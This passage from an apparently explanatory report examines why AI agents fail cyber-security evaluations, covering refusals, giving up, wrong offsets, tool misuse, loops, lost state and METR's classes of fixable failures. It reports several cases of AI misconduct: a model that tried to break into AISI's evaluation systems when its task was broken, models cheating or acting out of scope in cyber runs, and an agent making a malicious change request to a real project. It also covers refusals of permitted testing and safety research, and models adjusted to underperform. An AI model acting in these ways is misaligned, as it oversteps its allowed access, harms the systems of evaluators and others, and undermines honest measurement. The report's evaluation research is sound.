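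The exact percentages may also be unreliable. AISI instructed the scanner to report a statement even if the same message contradicted it, so "this looks impossible, but I'll try one more thing" could count as resignation. The scanner was not given the tool calls or the hidden reasoning. AISI spot-checked the scanner's answers but did not measure its error rate, and recommends that others measure it.

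### What the refusals did to B4's score

AISI concluded that it could not tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had never attempted. How much this matters depends on how the refusals were spread across tasks. AISI counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If B4 refused at random in 30% of its attempts, nearly every task still got several real attempts, and the score would be only slightly too low. If it refused the same tasks every time, about 30% of the tasks got no real attempt.

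B4 almost never used the command line or Python on seven of ten tasks, which suggests that the refusals were concentrated on particular tasks. This is only weak evidence, because AISI chose ten tasks that every model had failed.

It is safer to report refused runs separately and treat the overall score as a minimum than to exclude those runs from the calculation. The tasks a model refuses may differ in difficulty from those it accepts, perhaps because harder tasks look more like real attacks, so the success rate on accepted tasks may not apply to the rest.

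AISI thinks B4 might have scored much higher if these problems had been fixed, but that is a guess, because nobody tested how many of its failures a fix would remove. AISI says its data don't show which problems could be solved by different prompts, a different scaffold or a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training). It is therefore unknown which failures were "spurious", the evaluation group METR's term for failures that a little more elicitation would remove.

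Limited reasoning may have lowered some scores, in addition to refusals and resignations. A3 and A4 reasoned very little, even though AISI had set the reasoning models to "high" reasoning. The study also covered cyber tasks in general, so B4's 30% is not a refusal rate for binary exploitation. The newest of the nine models came out in May 2025, so the study gives no estimate for current models.

### Later reviews

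*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, April 2026) uses refusals in cyber runs as its worked example. The team, which included staff from AISI, METR and the US government's AI testing centre, had run agents on the 40 tasks of Cybench, a public capture-the-flag benchmark, and the scores were unexpectedly low. They read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found agents that called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.

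Dubois and colleagues then searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but missed clear refusals that used other words, and the wording varied between generations of models. "Not able" is also ambiguous, because an agent might write it about a forbidden step or about a server it could not reach. A phrase search like AISI's can show that a model refused many times, as it did for B4, but a low count may only mean that the search missed refusals.

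Newer models still refuse some tasks. GPT-5.4 refused 4% of the tasks in *ExploitGym*. Outside cyber security, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in safety research.

AISI's later transcript reviews have concentrated on rule-breaking. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, a language model labelled cyber runs in which an agent acted out of scope or broke the rules. Every model tested tried this in some runs, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI also reviewed 122 cyber runs, using automated scans and expert reading, after an agent made a malicious change request to a real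 open-source project. AISI was looking for unauthorised actions, so that review adds little about why agents fail.

### Exit reasons in 852 failed runs

A scaffold that lets agents give up can log that they did. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used such a scaffold to test nine models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, in which an agent must work out what a compiled program does and recover a hidden flag. Reverse engineering is a large part of binary exploitation, but these challenges don't require the agent to corrupt memory or take control of anything. In the scaffold, one planning agent directs others that run the tools. The default limits were $3 and 30 rounds of planning per challenge.

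Of the 852 failed runs, 50% ended because the agent had used up its budget, 25% because it gave up, and 19% because it reached the limit on planning rounds. Another 4% ended in tool errors, and 2% were killed or timed out. These shares differed widely between models.

| Model | Share of its failed runs, by exit reason |
|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.3) | Gave up 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | Budget 73%, gave up 24% |
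| GPT-5 | Budget 69%, planning rounds 26%, gave up 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Budget 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Budget 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Planning rounds 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Errors 37% |

Codex and GPT-5.4 accounted for nearly all the runs that gave up. The published solve rates imply roughly 180 failures for Codex and 170 for GPT-5.4. At the rates in the table, about 217 of these runs would have given up, compared with a total of about 213 for all nine models. The overall finding that agents give up in a quarter of their failures therefore reflects the mix of models in the study more than how agents behave in general.

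Codex made progress before it gave up. With the standard prompt it had the lowest solve rate of the nine models, at 44.7%, but it completed the largest share of the eight reverse-engineering stages that Benkraouda and colleagues score. In some of the transcripts, they found that it used the tools well and wrote working scripts, then stalled before turning the results into a flag. A rater who saw only the exit reason would miss how close some of these runs may have been to a solution.

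GPT-5.3-Codex behaved similarly in a different scaffold. It stopped early in every failed Linux run in KEX-bench, so the tendency probably comes from the model. GPT-5.4 was less consistent, stopping early in 80% of its Linux failures in KEX-bench, compared with 24% in *Reveree*. The scaffold, tasks and limits all differed, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the gap.

Even within one study, agents can do different amounts of work before running out of budget. GPT-5.4 reached the spending limit after 129 turns by the tool-running agents, and GPT-5 after 177, because each of GPT-5.4's turns cost more. In a summary of its work, AISI has since reported that raising limits on computation changes both agents' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. An exhausted budget is therefore poor evidence that an agent had nothing left to try.

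The errors also make one of the study's comparisons between models much less convincing. Benkraouda and colleagues argue that larger models are not reliably better at reverse engineering, partly because Opus 4.5 solved 51.8% of its challenges and the smaller Sonnet 4.5 solved 58.1%. But 37% of Opus 4.5's failures, or about 18% of all its runs, ended in errors. Without those runs, its solve rate would be about 63%, higher than Sonnet's. Some of the errors may have been the model's own fault, in which case it would be wrong to exclude them.

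All these figures come from one scaffold, with one attempt per combination of model, prompt and challenge. They also don't show whether an agent that gave up would have succeeded if it had continued, which only a rerun could test.

### When giving up is correct

Giving up is a fault if the agent could still have solved the task with its remaining budget. To judge this, a rater needs evidence from outside the run, such as a reference solution or another agent's success. The agent's failure and its confident statement that the task is impossible aren't enough to decide.

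A capture-the-flag challenge is designed to have a solution, so an agent that calls it unsolvable is wrong unless the task was set up incorrectly. A bug in real software may not be exploitable. When Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged bugs in *ExploitGym* unexploitable, some of those judgements may therefore have been right. A judgement was wrong if another model exploited the same bug under the same conditions.

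The agent's reason for stopping can also be checked. A1's final message gave missing program files as the reason. If the files were in the sandbox, the claim was false, and a simple search would have found them. If the organisers had left them out by mistake, the agent had found a faulty task. Some challenges deliberately give the agent only a network connection to the target. In that case, the files would be missing but the task would still be solvable.

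Raters should record what an agent gave up on, because abandoning an approach can be the right decision even when abandoning the task would be a mistake. In the heap challenge described earlier, Claude Code should have given up on the attack it kept retrying and restarted the target. A label of only "gave up" would not distinguish that useful decision from quitting the task with most of the budget unused.

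It is harder to say how long an agent should persist. In *Reveree*, 85% of the successes came within five minutes, and failed runs lasted six to eight times as long as successful ones. These figures don't show that agents should stop early, because easy challenges produce most of the quick successes, and an agent still working after five minutes probably has a hard one. Mythos Preview's late successes in *ExploitGym* are also a reason not to stop early.

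Persistence can also do harm. During one of its cyber tests, AISI accidentally misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. Instead of stopping, the model wrote code, ran it on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The model should have resigned, with a clear account of what it had tried and why the task seemed broken. A scheme that counts every resignation as an agent failure would have misclassified that outcome.

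## Wrong offsets, misused tools, loops and lost state

An agent that works until its budget runs out may still use that budget poorly. It may calculate with a wrong number, call a tool that isn't available, send the same failing input repeatedly, or lose track of something it found earlier. Behaviour labels record these mistakes but not their causes. METR covers many of the same behaviours but sorts them by how easily a developer could fix them.

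Each label needs a definition strict enough that two people reading the same log would apply it in the same way.

| Label | When it applies | Evidence a rater needs | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong offset | The agent relies on a distance or address that is wrong for the target at that moment | The number the agent used, the right number, and the source of the agent's number | A correct number in an exploit that fails for another reason |
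| Misused tool | A call fails or returns something useless because of how the agent made it | The call, its output, and a list of what the sandbox contained | A broken or missing tool |
| Loop | The agent repeats an action when nothing has changed that could lead to a different result | The repeated actions and everything that happened between them | Deliberate retries against a target that behaves differently each time |
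| Lost state | The agent contradicts or rediscovers something it had already established, or relies on something that is no longer true | The message that established the fact, the text the model received when it acted, and any change in the target | A fact the agent never had |

Few researchers have counted these behaviours. In 2024, Shao and colleagues published a table of failures on CTF challenges, but newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the table's proportions are only of historical interest. The best recent figures come from reverse engineering. Fujiwara and colleagues describe several of these behaviours in binary exploitation but don't count them.

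### Where a wrong number comes from

Suppose an agent leaks the address 70,500 and knows that it belongs to an item 500 places into a library. The library therefore starts at 70,000. If the function the agent wants is 1,200 places in, its address is 71,200. Real addresses are much longer, but the arithmetic is the same. The agent can go wrong in four ways:

- Invented: the agent uses 1,350 as the offset, though nothing it has read contains that number or would let it calculate it.
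- Misread: a tool printed 1,200, but the agent copied the number on the next line, or mistook hexadecimal (the base-16 notation most debuggers use) for decimal.
- Correct for a different build: the agent read 1,200 correctly from its copy of the library, but the server runs another version, in which the offset is 1,248.
- Stale: 71,200 was the right address when the agent calculated it, but the service has restarted since then and the library now starts at 90,000.

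All four can end in the same crash, but only the invented number is a hallucination, which here means something the model made up and treated as fact. In the other cases, the agent had real evidence and either handled it badly or had no way of knowing that it didn't apply.

To tell them apart, a rater has to trace the number back through the transcript, from the input that failed to the message where the number first appears, and look for a tool output that supports it. If a tool printed a different value for the same thing, the agent misread the output. If the values match, the rater compares the agent's copy of the file with the one on the server, and checks whether the target restarted after the agent obtained the number and before it used it.

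An agent may not have invented an offset that has no source in the log. It may have worked the offset out in hidden reasoning that nobody saved, or remembered it from training data, which probably includes offsets for common library versions. A rater can compare the offset with those in other published versions of the library. A match suggests that the agent remembered an offset that is correct for a different build. If there is no match and the reasoning is missing, "unsupported" is a safer label than "invented".

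Agents also guess on purpose, which is reasonable when only a few values are possible. An agent that describes its value as a guess isn't hallucinating.

A crash doesn't prove that the offset was wrong. The exploit may have used the right offset and failed because the heap was already corrupted, or because the agent sent the number in the wrong format. To confirm that the offset was wrong, the rater needs the correct value from a reference solution, a test on the same target, or a later attempt in which the agent corrected itself.

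The closest available count is the 429 submissions Lee and Brumley found in ExploitBench with hard-coded addresses that agents had leaked earlier or guessed. That total doesn't separate stale addresses from guesses, and it counts submissions rather than runs, so a single run could have contributed dozens. None of the studies described here counts misread numbers, or numbers from the wrong build, in exploitation runs.

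Agents fail in some closely similar ways at reverse engineering. In December 2025, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues tested three agents on 24 challenges from that year's competitions (*Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, 2026). The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, Codex CLI with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro. Each challenge was a program that checks a secret input, and the agent had up to three attempts to find an input it would accept.

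One of these programs ran on a modified version of WebAssembly, a compact code format that web browsers can run. The challenge's designers had scrambled the numbers that stand for its instructions. The agents relied on assumptions that were correct for standard WebAssembly but not for this version, and every one of them failed. Human competitors solved the challenge by checking the original software's public source code to see where it assigns the numbers.

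Another program used the XTEA cipher but contained constants that resemble those of other ciphers. In several runs, the agent concluded that the program used one of those other ciphers and then explained away the evidence against it. An agent that read the constants correctly could still misidentify the cipher, and a classification scheme that covers only invented or misread numbers would miss that error.

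### Bad calls and missing tools

A failed tool call may be the fault of the agent or the scaffold. The agent may call an available tool incorrectly, or call one that the sandbox doesn't contain. It may also call a tool correctly and fail because the scaffold supplied a broken one or left out one that the task needs. These cases often produce the same error output. For example, a "not found" error can appear because the agent made up the tool or because the organisers forgot to install it. Raters need a list of what the sandbox contained, and the surest check is to make a correct call in the same sandbox and see whether it works.

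Fujiwara and colleagues searched their logs for hallucinations about tools and found a different pattern in each agent. Claude Code made up paths to scripts for the Ghidra decompiler but never called a system command that wasn't installed. Codex CLI called unavailable system utilities but always wrote its own analysis scripts correctly. Neither pattern was related to how many tools the prompt mentioned. Both agents had the same system prompt, so it is unlikely to explain the difference, which could come from the models or the software around them.

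Calling a script that doesn't exist and calling a common utility that isn't installed deserve separate labels. In the first case, the agent is treating an invented path as real, while in the second it may just be checking whether the utility is installed, and trying it is often the quickest way to find out. Neither mistake matters much if the agent reads the error and moves on. Fujiwara and colleagues don't report how often the agents recovered or whether either mistake caused a run to fail. A rater can make the label more informative by adding whether the agent recovered and how many steps it took.

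Missing software caused failures in older tests. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined the execution logs of an earlier benchmark, InterCode-CTF. In many failed runs, the agent's script needed a Python library that wasn't installed, and the agent couldn't resolve the system errors it got when it tried to install the library. In others, the agent had a complete script and every library it needed but couldn't debug the script. The researchers saw similar patterns in the logs of a second benchmark, NYU CTF Bench.

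The study gives no counts for these failures, and the libraries it names, *cryptography* and *gmpy2*, are for cryptographic challenges, so it doesn't show how often missing libraries stop an agent in binary exploitation. It does show why "missing library" is too broad a label. If the sandbox had no internet access, no agent could have downloaded the library. If the agent could have installed the library but misread the error, the agent made a mistake. If the agent had all its libraries but couldn't fix its own script, it didn't have a tool problem.

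One of Ji and colleagues' examples is harder to classify. In a challenge called Mini RSA, the agent correctly saw that it had to factor a very large number. Online databases list the factors of many such numbers, but the agent instead tried one factoring algorithm after another until the attempts timed out. Ji and colleagues attribute this failure to missing tools or guidance. But if the agent had internet access, the tool was available and the agent didn't think to use it.

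Faults in a benchmark can look like failures by the agent. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now well behind the frontier, on live competitions and on NYU CTF Bench. Before testing, they found problems in 26 of the 206 benchmark challenges they considered: nine lacked files for building the target's container (its isolated environment), seven had inconsistent set-ups, five lacked some of the challenge's own files and five were misclassified.

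Lee and colleagues ran all three models in two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, with a limit of about $3 per attempt. Attempts failed most often because they reached the cost limit, execution stalled, or the agent gave up. EnIGMA runs were more likely to use up the budget because the agents explored at length, while D-CIPHER runs had more infrastructure or execution failures. Since the models were the same, the difference probably comes from the scaffolds.

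These three reasons describe how a run ended, so they can't replace a label for tool misuse. A stall is especially ambiguous. When a program is stuck waiting for keyboard input, the scaffold may offer no way to type any, or the agent may have used the ordinary command line instead of the scaffold's separate tool for interactive programs. Only the second is tool misuse, but the log could look much the same in both cases, with a command and no result.

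A tool can return misleading output even when an agent calls it correctly. In one of Nishizaka and colleagues' challenges, the decompiler's output suggested that the program checked its input with a function that never runs. Several agents analysed that function and got the wrong answer. In another challenge, Claude Code failed when it had a decompiler but succeeded when it had to read the processor's instructions directly, because the decompiler had hidden details the agent needed.

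Removing the decompiler made little difference overall. Claude Code solved 15 challenges with it and 17 without it, and Codex solved 14 either way. Each challenge got at most three attempts, so Claude Code's improvement could easily be chance. But when an agent makes sensible tool calls and reaches a wrong conclusion, the rater should check whether the tool's output was right before labelling the calls as misuse.

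### When repetition is a loop

Agents sometimes have good reason to repeat an action. If a bug depends on timing, the same input may fail nine times and work on the tenth. A service may also need a few seconds to restart. Repeating an action is a loop only if the agent has learned nothing new and the target hasn't changed between attempts.

Both halves of the definition need some judgement. Renaming a variable in a script and running it again doesn't count as changing the action, but adding a line to print a value does, because the next run will provide new information. The scheme also has to set a threshold for how many repeats make a loop. Repeating a failed attempt once is a reasonable check, and raters who start counting loops at the third identical attempt will report far more of them than raters who start at the tenth.

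Benkraouda and colleagues measured repetition automatically in the *Reveree* runs. Their measure is the share of an agent's shell commands that match a command it had already issued, once minor differences are removed. They compared solved and failed runs on the challenges from NYU-CTF, the harder of their two sources, using a statistic called Cliff's delta:

Cliff's delta = (share of pairs in which the solved run has the higher value) − (share in which the failed run has the higher value)

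Every solved run is paired with every failed run. A delta of 0 means neither group tends to be higher, and −1 means every failed run had a higher value than every solved run. For command repetition, delta was between −0.36 and −0.48, depending on the comparison. Leaving ties aside, the failed run was more repetitive in 68% to 74% of pairs.

Repetition is clearly associated with failure, but in more than a quarter of pairs the solved run repeated itself more than the failed one. An evaluator who stopped every repetitive run would therefore stop some that would have succeeded.

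Failed runs may contain more repeated commands partly because they lasted much longer than solved ones. As a run gets longer, each new command has more earlier commands to match, so repeats become more likely even if the agent's behaviour doesn't get worse. Comparing only the first 30 commands of each run, for example, would show how much of the gap remains.

The measure also ignores what happens between two identical commands. An agent that edits a script and reruns it under the same name issues the same command even though the script has changed, so repeated commands aren't always loops. Such edits can't easily explain the gap, because solved runs spent more of their time on scripts and should therefore have looked more repetitive.

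Other behaviours also differed between the two groups. The table gives the range of Cliff's delta for each behaviour. A positive value means the behaviour was more common in solved runs.

| Behaviour | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|
| Going from reading code directly to writing or running a script | +0.22 to +0.38 |
| Share of time on scripts | +0.09 to +0.34 |
| Switching between kinds of activity | +0.04 to +0.23 |
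| Time running or debugging the program | −0.16 to −0.30 |
| Analysing the whole program again | −0.21 to −0.26 |
| Repeating commands | −0.36 to −0.48 |

Benkraouda and colleagues expect this pattern to persist in future models because it held for every model they tested. But it may not hold for exploitation. In their challenges, an agent can often find the flag by reading the code and writing a script, so a long time in the debugger may mean the agent is struggling. An agent that has to control a program's memory usually can't succeed without the debugger.

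Repetitive work was common in a much larger set of logs. Li, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Implicit Patterns in LLM-Based Binary Analysis*, had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, search 521 programs from device firmware for vulnerabilities. They analysed one session per program, or 99,563 steps in total. They used fixed rules to find what they call path lock-in, in which the agent keeps working on one function or suspected bug and pays little attention to alternatives. It occurred in 509 of the 521 sessions.

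That number isn't a failure rate. Li and colleagues don't treat lock-in as a fault, since staying on one path helps an agent keep a long analysis coherent, and they decline to link any of their patterns to success. Their figures also show that we can't use lock-in to tell good sessions from bad ones. Only 12 sessions had no lock-in, and 198 sessions reported at least one vulnerability, so at least 186 of those 198 had lock-in.

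They also found that the agent's commands formed a cycle in 92.5% of lock-in segments, meaning that the agent returned to a type of command it had used before. An agent completes a cycle if it disassembles a function, looks up where the program calls that function, and then disassembles the caller, even though each step gives it new code to read. These cycles therefore don't meet the definition of a loop either.

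Nishizaka and colleagues come closer to measuring unproductive persistence, because they looked only at failures. Two evaluators independently read the logs of every challenge that an agent had failed three times, and settled their disagreements by discussion. From the recurring problems they derived four weaknesses. Claude Code and Codex each worked with and without a decompiler, which makes five set-ups with ChatGPT, and 41 of the 120 combinations of set-up and challenge ended in failure. Adding up the published labels gives these totals:

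| Weakness | What the agent does | Failures with this label, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan persistence | Keeps to a poor plan after repeated setbacks | 26 |
| Context limitation | Struggles to retain or return to earlier evidence in a long run | 16 |
| Over-trust in observations | Treats tool output or its own hypotheses as fact without checking | 13 |
| Training bias | Assumes the program follows patterns common in training data | 7 |

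A failure can have more than one label, and all 41 failures come from 12 challenges, so one unusual challenge can shift the totals considerably. Two challenges that all five set-ups failed account for ten of the 26 plan-persistence labels.

Plan persistence also includes more than loops. On one challenge, agents used a technique that automatically explores a program's possible paths, and some runs continued with it even after the number of paths grew out of control. An agent in that position may change its settings on every attempt and still make no progress. A rater who looks only for loops would miss such a run because no action is repeated exactly.

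The plan persistence label may also describe the consequence of an earlier mistake. Codex failed one fairly easy challenge both with and without a decompiler, and plan persistence is the only weakness listed for either failure. However, Nishizaka and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that Codex had misunderstood how to use the files supplied with the challenge. Codex did persist with a bad plan, but it needed to correct that misunderstanding.

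In binary exploitation, an agent can also repeat itself because it can't see that something is damaged. On the heap challenge, Claude Code kept retrying after its first step had corrupted the heap's records. An agent that believes it is one small correction away from success will keep trying similar inputs. This is sensible if the agent is right, but it doesn't help once the heap is corrupted.

In such a run, a rater can check whether the target restarted between attempts and whether the agent had a tool that would have shown it the state of the heap. Damage from an earlier attempt can't carry over into a fresh process, although the same input may cause the same damage again. An agent that had such a tool and never used it missed a chance to find the problem. If no tool was available, "loop" still accurately describes what the agent did, but it is weak evidence about the agent's skill. Fujiwara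 and colleagues suggest letting agents inspect the heap's records at each stage, so that they can detect corruption before they build on it.

### What the agent lost

An agent can act on bad information about its own run for three reasons. The scaffold may have removed a fact from the model's context, the agent may fail to use a fact that is still there, or the agent may correctly remember a fact that is no longer true because the target has changed.

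To tell the first two apart, a rater needs a record of what the model received at each step, or at least of when the scaffold shortened the conversation and what it kept. The usual transcript keeps every message, including those the scaffold had already stopped sending to the model. A rater who finds the missing fact in message 40 may conclude that the agent ignored it at message 300, when message 40 was no longer in the model's input. In the invented run against the note-keeping service, the summary left out the remark about the library, and only a copy of that summary would show the omission.

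Li and colleagues kept such a record. Their sessions had a median length of 160 steps and were often too long for one context window, so the scaffold periodically started a new instance of the model with a compressed summary of the work so far. The log includes each reset. A rater could compare the summary with the earlier messages and check whether the agent later contradicted anything the summary had omitted. Li and colleagues, who studied how agents choose what to explore, don't report such a comparison.

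In 489 of the 521 sessions, the agent returned at least once to a path it had mentioned and put aside. Such returns were rare, at about two per session, and nearly half came in the last tenth of the session. Some of that lateness follows from the definition, because an agent can't return to a path until it has spent some time away from it.

The best available figure for lost facts is the 16 of 41 failures that Nishizaka and colleagues attribute to context limitation. It covers only reverse engineering, and none of the studies described here gives an equivalent for binary exploitation. It probably also overstates how often agents forgot facts, because five of the 16 labels come from a single challenge that was hard to debug. Nishizaka and colleagues argue that protection against debugging strains the context by making runs longer, but no agent found a workable way to observe this program,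 so the agents had few facts to lose.

Repeated analysis is a more direct sign. Benkraouda and colleagues counted how often an agent analysed the whole program from scratch when the run had already produced the results. On the NYU-CTF challenges, GPT-5 did this 9.6 times per run on average, GPT-5.4 5.3 times, Codex 2.2 times and Claude Opus 4.7 1.4 times. These repeats wasted work, but models that repeated less weren't always more successful. Codex solved 28% of the challenges, compared with 39% for GPT-5.

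The scaffold may cause some of the repeats. If the planning agent in Benkraouda and colleagues' scaffold, D-CIPHER, doesn't pass on an earlier result, the next agent has to produce it again. In the combined log this looks like forgetting, although the agent that repeated the work never had the result.

Asking the planner to take notes did little to reduce repeated analysis. Benkraouda and colleagues tested a prompt that told it to maintain a list of established facts and open hypotheses. Averaged over four models, agents with this prompt reanalysed the whole program 3.0 times per run, compared with 3.2 for the standard prompt. Two other prompts, one that made the agent reason before each action and one that made it reflect on failed attempts, reduced this to about 1. The scaffold didn't force the planner to keep its list up to date, so this isn't a fair test of a permanent notes file, but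 it suggests that agents can have the facts in writing and still redo the work.

"Lost state" is the wrong label for an agent that fails to use something it learned in training, because the agent hasn't lost anything during the run. Ji and colleagues asked GPT-4o 459 questions about techniques from pwn challenges. It chose the right answer to 88% of them when given options, but gave an acceptable answer to only 49% without options. Part of this drop is due to lucky guesses in the multiple-choice version and strict marking in the other, but it probably also shows that a model can recognise a technique and still not think of it when needed.

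An agent may remember everything correctly and still rely on outdated facts because the target has changed. The service may have restarted and loaded its libraries at new addresses, or an earlier attempt may have altered the heap. To identify these cases, the rater needs evidence from the target, such as a restart log or memory snapshot, because the agent's messages will show only that it kept using a fact that used to be true.

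An agent that sends a stale address nineteen times has used a wrong offset, lost track of state and entered a loop. If a scheme allows only one label, raters will choose different ones for the same run, and the totals will depend on their preferences. Allowing several labels would count the one mistake in three totals. Recording the message number at which each behaviour begins takes little effort and shows readers that the restart came first, then the stale address, then the eighteen repeats.

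## METR's division of failures by how easily they are fixed

In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines that sort agents' failures by how easily they can be fixed. A developer can't tell this just from knowing what an agent did wrong. The guidelines cover elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, scaffolds or training.

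METR was concerned that a model might fail a test today and pass it after a little more work. Someone who stole the model could train it further, and ordinary users might find a prompt or tool that the evaluators had missed. A developer could even have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the evaluation while leaving most of the underlying ability intact. Evaluators cannot try every improvement in advance, so METR proposes that they do some basic elicitation, look at the failures that remain, and judge which of them a moderate amount of further work would remove.

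### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

| Class | Definition | What the evaluator does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Unrelated to underlying ability, and easy to remove with a bug fix, a little training or some work on the scaffold. The same fix works on almost any set of tasks. | Fixes the problem and reruns the task, patches the mistake and lets the run continue, or counts the run as a success |
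| Real | Has no obvious fix, and more elicitation may or may not help | Tries to remove it before the final test, then leaves any that remain as failures |
| Tradeoff | Has an easy fix for this task, but the fix may cause problems on other tasks | Chooses in advance to treat it as spurious, or works on it before the final test and then lets it stand |

A failure is spurious if the scaffold accidentally cuts off the end of the task instructions. A refusal on ethical grounds is also spurious, because METR expects a small amount of training to remove it. Reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept is a real failure. If an agent runs out of tokens because it checks every step so carefully, the failure is a tradeoff, since telling the agent to hurry would help on that task but cause careless mistakes on others.

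"Real" is an unfortunate name because it suggests that the model lacks the skill. METR's definition also includes failures caused by scaffolding that is too simple, provided that better tools would take a lot of work to design or build. Suppose an agent keeps corrupting the heap because it can't see the heap's records, and an engineer would need three months to write a tool that displays them clearly. The failure would count as real even if the model could use that tool well. If somebody then published the tool, the failure would become easy to fix and move to another class, even though the model hadn't changed.

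The spurious class covers equally varied causes, including bad habits of the model, poor prompts, broken tools, crashed servers and faulty tasks. A rater using METR's classes is therefore predicting how easily a failure can be fixed, not labelling its cause, and can predict correctly without knowing whether the model or the scaffold was at fault.

METR based the classes on its experience of testing models. It acknowledged that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method or checked experimentally that the types of failure behave as expected, and it called the recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

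### Development tasks, test tasks and outside review

If an evaluator improves an agent on the same tasks used to score it, the agent may become good at those tasks and little else. METR therefore separates a development set, on which the evaluator can experiment freely, from a test set that supplies the result. In its companion protocol for a whole evaluation, METR suggests the public part of its task collection as a starting point for the development set, and the private part for the test set.

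The evaluator runs the agent on the development set, identifies the most important causes of failure, works on them and repeats. This stage ends when the evaluator has dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type. If new types keep appearing as old ones disappear, it can end after the five biggest. During this stage, the evaluator decides which tradeoffs to patch during the test. Under the detailed procedure, the evaluator can also choose real failures to patch, but according to the method's summary, those should be left alone.

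After the test, an outside reviewer can read the transcripts to check that the evaluator followed the rules. Every run that still counts as a failure needs a summary of what happened and why. The reviewer then checks that the failure is real or a tradeoff, and that the evaluator had a good reason for not removing it, such as having tried and failed on the development set. METR's wording requires only one of these conditions. That would let a spurious failure stand merely because it hadn't appeared during development, so METR presumably meant to require both.

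The evaluators also state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggests testing this claim later by asking another team to try. This is a better check than rereading the transcripts, because the other team could find an easy fix for a failure the evaluators considered real.

METR deliberately makes it harder to discard spurious successes than spurious failures. An evaluator may exclude or rerun runs because of spurious failures, but METR treats a significantly lower score afterwards as evidence of gaming. When a success may be spurious, for instance because a scoring bug accepted a wrong answer, METR recommends changing and rerunning the task only if there is a clear bug in the agent or task code, or if a new human attempt shows that the task has become significantly easier. These rules make sense for an evaluator who is worried about missing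 a dangerous ability. They are less suitable for a researcher who wants to know why agents fail and has no reason to prefer errors in one direction.

### The same behaviour in different classes

METR's guidelines include long lists of failures in each class, and very similar behaviours turn up in different lists.

| Behaviour | Spurious | Tradeoff | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up | The agent abandons the task with plenty of budget left | The agent drops one approach too easily instead of fixing its mistakes | |
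| Repetition | The agent has a habit of choosing the same unhelpful action | The agent pursues a poor strategy for too long | |
| Losing information | A bug cuts off the instructions or garbles past actions | A summary or shortened history omits something important | The model struggles to use information that is still in its context |
| Making things up | The agent repeatedly imagines one kind of thing, such as a particular tool | The agent guesses at something it could have looked up | |
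| Running out of budget | Someone set the limit incorrectly | The agent spends too much on careful checking | The agent misjudges costs, sometimes too high and sometimes too low |
| Missing knowledge | A few general facts in every prompt would be enough | | The agent lacks expertise, or a hint specific to the task |

A behaviour label alone therefore doesn't determine the class. "Gave up" could be spurious or a tradeoff, and "lost state" could be any of the three. Raters also need to see how the agent behaves in other transcripts, because METR's test for a spurious bad habit is that it appears several times and mostly errs in the same direction. If an agent always assumes a hard task must contain a mistake, training can correct the habit. If it makes that assumption on some tasks and the opposite one on others, there's no simple correction to teach it.

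METR also expects that an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could spot and correct a spurious habit. In binary exploitation, such a person could notice that an agent had refused the task or had stopped with half its budget left. They couldn't judge whether it had abandoned a heap attack too early, because that depends on whether the attack could still have worked.

METR's lists leave room for disagreement. They class summarising past work in a way that loses information as a tradeoff, but difficulty compressing everything important from a long task into the context as a real failure. If a summary omits a leaked address, one rater might blame that summary and call the failure a tradeoff, while another might think any summary of so long a run would have lost something and call it real.

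Whether a failure is classed as real or spurious can also depend on the other tasks in the test. For example, an agent might be given a standing instruction to check that the server uses the supplied version of a library. In a test made up entirely of attacks on network services with supplied libraries, this instruction would be useful on nearly every task, so the failures it prevents look spurious. In METR's general collection, which also includes machine learning and data analysis, it would be irrelevant to most tasks, so the same failures would count as real.

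The invented attack on the note-keeping service, in which the agent used an offset from the wrong library, includes failures of every class. Quitting after 41 of the 60 minutes is spurious. The summary dropped the remark about the library, which is a tradeoff. The agent noticed the mismatch and used the wrong copy anyway, which is bad reasoning and probably a real failure. If the organisers packed the wrong file, the task had a bug, and task bugs are always spurious. Sending the same input nineteen times could be a habit or a poor strategy, depending on the agent's other runs. Whether the run stays a failure or the agent gets another chance depends on which of these the evaluator decides mattered most.

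### Half of GPT-4o's failures

In August 2024, METR tried the scheme on GPT-4o. The agent had a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a tool for submitting answers, and it attempted each of 77 tasks ten times. Most of the tasks were unrelated to exploitation. The closest were capture-the-flag challenges, an attack on a small web application, and recovering a password from a program without a debugger or decompiler.

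Trained annotators read 152 failed runs and identified the most important mistake in each. METR classed 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as tradeoffs. It also sorted them into 17 types. The most common were bad reasoning (43), a bad plan (25), submitting an answer too early (18), bad code (15) and misreading a result (12).

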